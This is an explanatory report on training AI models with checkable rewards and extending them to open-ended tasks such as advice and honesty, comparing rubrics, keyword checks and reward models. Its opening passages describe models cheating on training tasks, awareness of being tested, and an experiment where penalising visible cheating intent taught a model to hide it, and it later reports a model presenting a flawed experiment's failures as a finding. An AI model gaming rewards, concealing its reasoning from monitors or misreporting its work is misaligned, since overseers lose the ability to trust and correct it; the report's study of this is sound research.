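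OpenAI also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, its GPT-6 Astra model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its GPT-5.6 Sol model. OpenAI credits changes ranging from the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much the better grading contributed. It acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested limits what its alignment evaluations can show.

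The most direct remedy is to fix the tasks. Jose and Stastny's repaired environment shows that this can work when the developer knows the weaknesses, but finding them is difficult. Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had about three hours of human review per task, and its makers had also used an AI agent to look for ways to cheat. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor then had Claude Opus 4.5 check whether each task's tests covered its instructions. The model flagged 15 tasks. Gabor judged that ten had real gaps and two were false alarms, but lacked the expertise to assess the other three.

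Such audits take few enough resources to run on training tasks too, where a gap does more harm. But every repair to a public benchmark makes new scores harder to compare with old ones, as a benchmark maintainer pointed out in reply to Gabor.

Monitoring can catch some of the remaining cheating, and OpenAI now widely monitors its deployed models for misbehaviour. But using the same monitor to supply a reward is risky. In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI researchers, which Rogero describes, penalising a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat could teach it to hide the intention and keep cheating. A developer who wants the written reasoning to remain useful as evidence therefore has to be careful about training on it.

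## Can verifiable rewards be extended to open-ended tasks?

People want AI models to be honest, give good advice and behave acceptably when acting for them. These tasks are open-ended: many responses are acceptable, and there is no stored answer to check them against. Researchers have found several ways to reward good responses anyway, each using a substitute for the answer key, such as a sample response or a list of criteria. A model trained this way may learn to satisfy the substitute without giving people what they need.

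### Why good advice is hard to check

Suppose a user writes, "I've been offered a promotion in another city, but my partner doesn't want to move. What should I do?" A program that tries to mark the replies right or wrong has four problems:

- Many different replies are good. One might suggest a trial year, and another might first ask about money. They have few words in common, so a program that compares replies with one of them would reject the other.
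- People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the advice, because some put work first and others put family first. An answer key would have to take a side.
- The consequences take years to appear, and nobody ever sees how the other choice would have turned out.
- The user may know less than the model. If the reply explains how the move would affect a pension, the user may be unable to tell whether the explanation is right. Research on scalable oversight is about this problem.

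Honesty is even harder to verify. A checker can compare a statement with the facts, but a wrong date may be an honest mistake, and a reply can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, for example by leaving out a medicine's main side effect. Grading honesty would require knowing what information the model had and what impression the reader took away. The same action can also be helpful or harmful depending on the circumstances. For example, deleting a folder is harmful unless the user asked for it.

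Some parts of these tasks can still be checked:

| Aim | What a program can check | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Whether a cited paper exists and contains the quoted words | Whether the reply leaves a false impression |
| Good advice | Whether the deadlines and sums are right | Whether the advice suits this person |
| Acceptable conduct | Whether an agent opened a forbidden file or made a payment | Whether an action that no rule mentions was appropriate |

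*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harmful request. A good reply should explain the risk, refuse, cite the relevant rule and offer a safer alternative. A program can look for the rule and the alternative, but someone has to judge whether the request was harmful.

Checks like these are useful, especially for catching actions that are never acceptable. They are risky as the whole reward, because the model then gets no reward for anything they don't measure. If the reward depends only on whether the citations are real, a model can earn it by citing real papers that don't support its claims.

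### Comparing an answer with a reference

The most modest extension is to use checker models, which some developers already use for mathematics, in many other subjects. The General-Reasoner project collected 230,000 questions with reference answers, mostly in science and engineering but with some in subjects such as business and history, and used a small checker model to supply the reward. In a later experiment with the same checker, a response scored 1 if its answer matched the reference, 0 if it did not, and −0.5 if it had no recognisable final answer.

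Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, compared the 4-billion-parameter version with the untrained model it came from. The trained model scored 50.0% on GPQA Diamond and the untrained model scored 43.4%, a difference of 13 questions.

This method covers more subjects, but not really more kinds of question. It can reward a model for naming the treaty that ended a war, but not for arguing well about whether the treaty was fair. Checker models also make errors, which a model in training can learn to exploit.

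### The likelihood of the reference answer

Two methods from 2025, VeriFree and RLPR, train models without a checker. Suppose the question is why a bridge's bolts failed, and the reference answer is "metal fatigue". The model writes its working, then the training program appends the reference answer and calculates the probability the model assigns to it. Working that describes repeated loads and spreading cracks might make "metal fatigue" 70% likely, while working that attributes the failure to rust might make it 5% likely. The reward is based on that probability, so training favours the first explanation.

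This method doesn't need a program to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, which removes a common source of error. But it works less well as answers get longer. If the model gives each word a probability of 0.8, the probability of a ten-word answer is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and that of a hundred-word answer is about 2 in 10 billion. Averaging the word probabilities avoids such tiny numbers, but then "the" and "of" count as much as "fatigue".

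Jiang and colleagues point out that the experiments with these methods used answers of about ten words. When they tried RLPR on longer, open-ended responses, it performed slightly worse than an ordinary reward model.

### Checkable features from a sample response

Jiang and colleagues' method, published in January 2026, turns a good sample response into a set of small checks. A language model lists the key points that a response should cover and picks keywords from the sample for each point. The model also writes short programs that check style features such as length and formatting. During training, simple rules apply these checks, and the reward is the average of a content score and a style score.

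The content score depends on which keywords appear and in what order. For each key point, it is

$$\frac{\text{length of the longest sequence of keywords in the same order}}{\text{length of the longer keyword list}}$$

The final content score averages this over the key points. Suppose the question is why leaves turn yellow in autumn, and the sample's keywords for one key point are "shorter days", "chlorophyll", "carotenoids" and "yellow", in that order. A reply that uses the last three in order scores 3/4 for that key point.

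Matching keywords doesn't test whether a statement is true. "Shorter days have no effect on chlorophyll, and carotenoids never make leaves yellow" contains all four keywords in order and scores 1. A correct reply that explains how trees stop replacing their green pigment and uncover the yellow beneath might score only 1/4. Jiang and colleagues reduce this problem by using three sample responses and taking the best match for each point, but a false statement that contains the keywords can still score 1.

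They compared several rewards by training Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 open-ended prompts. The table gives the average over five tests of conversation and instruction-following. (The average mixes four percentages with one score out of ten, so it is useful only for comparison.)

| Training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Random rewards | 11.0 | 12.6 |
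| Word overlap with the sample | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Likelihood of the sample (RLPR) | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Rubric with a model as grader | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Keywords and style checks | 31.1 | 39.8 |
| Imitation of 10,000 samples | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Imitation of 100,000 samples | 30.5 | 38.5 |

Random rewards barely helped on the open-ended tests, although they raised the smaller model's score on MATH from 54.0% to 59.7%, almost as much as the keyword method did (60.6%). What the reward measures therefore seems to matter much more for gains on open-ended tests than for gains on MATH.

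The keyword method ranked first and needed just 0.71% more computing than random rewards. But its lead over imitation with ten times as many samples was only 0.6 and 1.3 points. GPT-4o-mini both wrote the sample responses and extracted the features, so the method mostly teaches a model to cover what GPT-4o-mini would have covered. A reply can therefore lose points for having a better idea than the sample response.

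### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading a response, usually with a weight for each one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses rubrics in training, with a language model as the grader. OpenAI's HealthBench tests models on medical conversations using rubrics written by doctors.

In an invented example, a user writes, "My mother is 74 and takes a blood thinner. She hit her head in a fall yesterday and has a headache, but she refuses to see a doctor. What should I do?" The first reply, two sentences long, tells the user to take her to an emergency department now, because blood thinners make bleeding inside the skull more likely. The second, longer reply explains the same risk, lists warning signs such as vomiting and confusion, and suggests kind ways to persuade her. It then advises going to an emergency department today if any of those signs appear, and otherwise waiting to see how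 she feels.

| Criterion | Weight | First reply | Second reply, lenient grader | Second reply, strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends emergency care today | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Explains the risk from blood thinners | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Lists warning signs | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Suggests how to persuade her | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Recommends aspirin for the headache | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 20 | | 12 (60%) | 20 (100%) | 12 (60%) |

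The second reply is dangerous because it could delay urgent care, yet a lenient grader gives it full marks. Even a strict grader scores it as highly as the first reply, because the points it earns on minor criteria make up for failing the most important one. In a training run, GRPO would favour the second reply with the lenient grader and treat both replies the same with the strict one.

One fix is to give 0 to any reply that fails the first criterion. With a strict grader, the second reply then scores 0 and the first keeps its 60%. The lenient grader would still accept the second reply, so the criterion should also be reworded to require emergency care today even if no other signs appear. But someone has to notice the gap first, and training will produce replies that exploit gaps the rubric's writer did not foresee.

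Experts can read, debate and correct a rubric, which is hard to do with the single number from a reward model. Rubrics also give partial credit, so a group of imperfect replies can still provide a training signal. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, however, a rubric did no better than a reward model. The grader was GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one might do better.

The grader is often the weak point. RAND, a research organisation, compared five ways of using a model to grade with a rubric. It describes existing model graders as biased, not robust and often at odds with experts, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields. Good rubrics are most valuable in these fields, where wrong verdicts also do the most harm.

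### Environments that return detailed feedback

A rubric's total score also doesn't show which part of a response caused a failure. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), mostly from the Chinese company Ant Group, tried to supply that information while training a model to write small web applications. The requirements for a kitchen timer, for example, might include showing 00:00 at the start and counting down after the user presses a button.

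The environment first gives each application a graded reward:

1. An application in the wrong format or with errors in its source code earns 0.
2. One that passes those checks but would fail when run earns 0.1.
3. One that should run earns between 0.2 and 1, depending on which requirements it violates and how badly.

For the third group, the formula is

$$R = 0.2 + 0.8(1-P)$$

where P is the sum of the penalties, capped just below 1. If a timer has two faults with penalties of 0.2 and 0.1, its reward is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76. A reward that gave 1 only to perfect applications would give this one 0, the same as a blank page.

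The environment also looks for the code responsible for each fault. If an application scores below its group's average, training discourages the directly responsible code three times as strongly as unrelated code. If a faulty application scores above average, training reinforces the suspect code slightly less strongly than the rest. By contrast, GRPO normally treats every word of a response alike.

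| Training | Average pass rate on MiniAppBench |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.85% |
| Then all-or-nothing reward | 27.00% |
| Then graded reward | 33.00% |
| Then graded reward and feedback on faulty code | 41.25% |

The all-or-nothing reward produced almost no improvement. This is expected because GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same task, and the rewards rarely differ when hardly any attempt is perfect. Locating the faults helped more than grading the results. Another version of the training discouraged faulty code even in applications that scored above average, and its pass rate was only 37.00%.

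The full method did not help with every type of application. The pass rate for tools, one of the six types, fell from 31.58% to 24.14%. Jin and colleagues averaged the results of eight evaluation runs, which reduces the effect of chance in testing but not in training.

The environment also relies on a model's judgment to infer from the source code how an application will behave, so it can misjudge a button that looks right in the code but does not work. Web applications are easier to evaluate than advice, because people can usually agree on whether a timer counts down and can check in seconds.

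### Separating the questions from the reward

These methods change the training questions and the reward together, so it is hard to tell which one matters. Yin and colleagues varied them separately in a study first released in May 2026. In each run, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model not yet tuned to act as an assistant, on 5,000 prompts from competition mathematics, many academic fields, or ordinary chat. The reward came from either a checker or a reward model that was not given a reference answer. Every run used the same training algorithm, PPO, and the same number of passes through the data.

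| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–2026 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Many fields | Checker | 77.6% | 12.1% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
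| Many fields | Reward model | 78.6% | 11.4% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

The two chat tests measure how often an AI judge prefers the model's response to another model's. The table has no row for chat with a checker because the chat prompts have no reference answers.

The prompts and the reward made little difference to scores in mathematics and code. The model trained only on chat scored within a point of the one trained with a mathematics checker on MATH-500 and HumanEval. The model trained with the checker did slightly better on AIME, the hardest of these tests, by the equivalent of two or three problems out of 90, and scored about five points higher on MBPP, a second coding test.

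On the chat tests, the type of reward and the type of prompt both mattered, and changing both had the largest effect. Replacing the checker with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval for the mathematics prompts and 12.7 for the prompts from many fields. One correct response to a competition problem can be only slightly more helpful than another, so the reward model has few differences to reward. With the reward model, switching from mathematics to chat prompts added another 26.9 points.

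More checkable data doesn't seem to close the gap. General-Reasoner trained on 46 times as many questions as the models in the table, but its AlpacaEval score was only 30.3%. By contrast, increasing the number of chat prompts from about 1,000 to 5,000 raised the score from 34.8% to 61.2%, although the models given more prompts also trained for more steps.

A developer can use both rewards. Yin and colleagues also trained a model first with the mathematics checker and then with the reward model on chat. It reached 83.2% on MATH-500, better than any run in the table, and 80.3% on Arena-Hard. But its AlpacaEval score was 48.8%, well below that of the model trained only on chat.

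The main pattern also appeared in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and with two smaller reward models. The size of the chat advantage is less certain because it depends on the judge. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced an older Qwen model as the judge, the chat-trained model scored 21.9% on AlpacaEval and the mathematics-trained model scored 8.9%. The chat-trained model's lead shrank from 31 points to 13.

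It is doubtful how far this applies to leading models. The runs were short, with responses of at most 3,072 tokens, and small Qwen models can make large early gains in mathematics from training on a single problem or even with random rewards. The main comparison did not include random rewards, so the similar results on mathematics may partly reflect abilities that almost any training would bring out. The reward model may also score correct mathematics higher, as Yin and colleagues suggest, in which case its scores gave the chat run some signal about correctness.

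Treating a preferred response as a good one also creates a problem for alignment. Earlier experiments showed that training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing. A rise in AlpacaEval from 30% to 61% is evidence that replies became more appealing, which could happen without any improvement in honesty.

### Does progress on checkable tasks carry over?

The same study contains some of the best evidence that it does. Training with a mathematics checker and no chat prompts raised the small model's Arena-Hard score from 26.5% to 64.2%. Part of that gain probably came from learning to give orderly answers, which a model trained only to predict text does unreliably. Even so, the gain is large for a reward that did not measure whether replies were helpful.

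The best current models are also good at many tasks without checkable answers. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to make something impressive to share with readers, and judged the resulting video to be about as good as a human expert's. Mollick calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, defined as one that matches most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. In Mollick's view, the remaining gaps no longer come from simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. This is one writer's judgment of one demonstration, but an automatic test would not have measured the video's quality.

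Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. In the October round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace, roughly the context a new employee would have, and one attempt per task without human help.

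The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the work. Epoch AI could hand over the task if a model scored 100%, but at any lower score a person has to find and fix the faults. The criteria the models met may also have been the easier ones.

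A checker would miss some flaws in an experiment's design. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The code ran and the percentages may well have been correct, but the design flaw made the conclusion wrong.

The November round also covered six models, and again none met the employee standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ greatly on open-ended work. However, both rounds used a small set of tasks from one organisation, whose staff also set the standard. With 11 equally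 weighted tasks, each would account for about 9% of a model's average.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They are particularly concerned about forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research, because most evaluations behind these forecasts use easily verified tasks. In their own first trials of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the AI agents' papers.

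Those rejections are good evidence of a gap, but one round of trials can't show that it is growing. Epoch AI's two rounds give a rough idea of the trend, if their scores are comparable, and only OpenAI's results fit a growing gap. OpenAI's score on real work stayed at 65% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, while its score on the benchmark index rose from 169 to about 174. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's score on real work rose from 65% to 82%, and its index score rose from 166 to 174, a record according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

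It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from training on checkable rewards. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment. This result would be expected if developers train mostly on tasks that a program can check. But clearly defined tasks also tend to need less background knowledge and fewer decisions about what to do next, so they might be easier under any training method. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* says that the tasks in tests of professional work are well defined and largely self-contained, so high scores would suggest that people could delegate more of the work, not that AI could do a whole job.

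Repeating the same open-ended tasks with the same graders would measure the trend better. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly. But a fixed set of tasks becomes too easy as models improve. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates chart-making in its own work.
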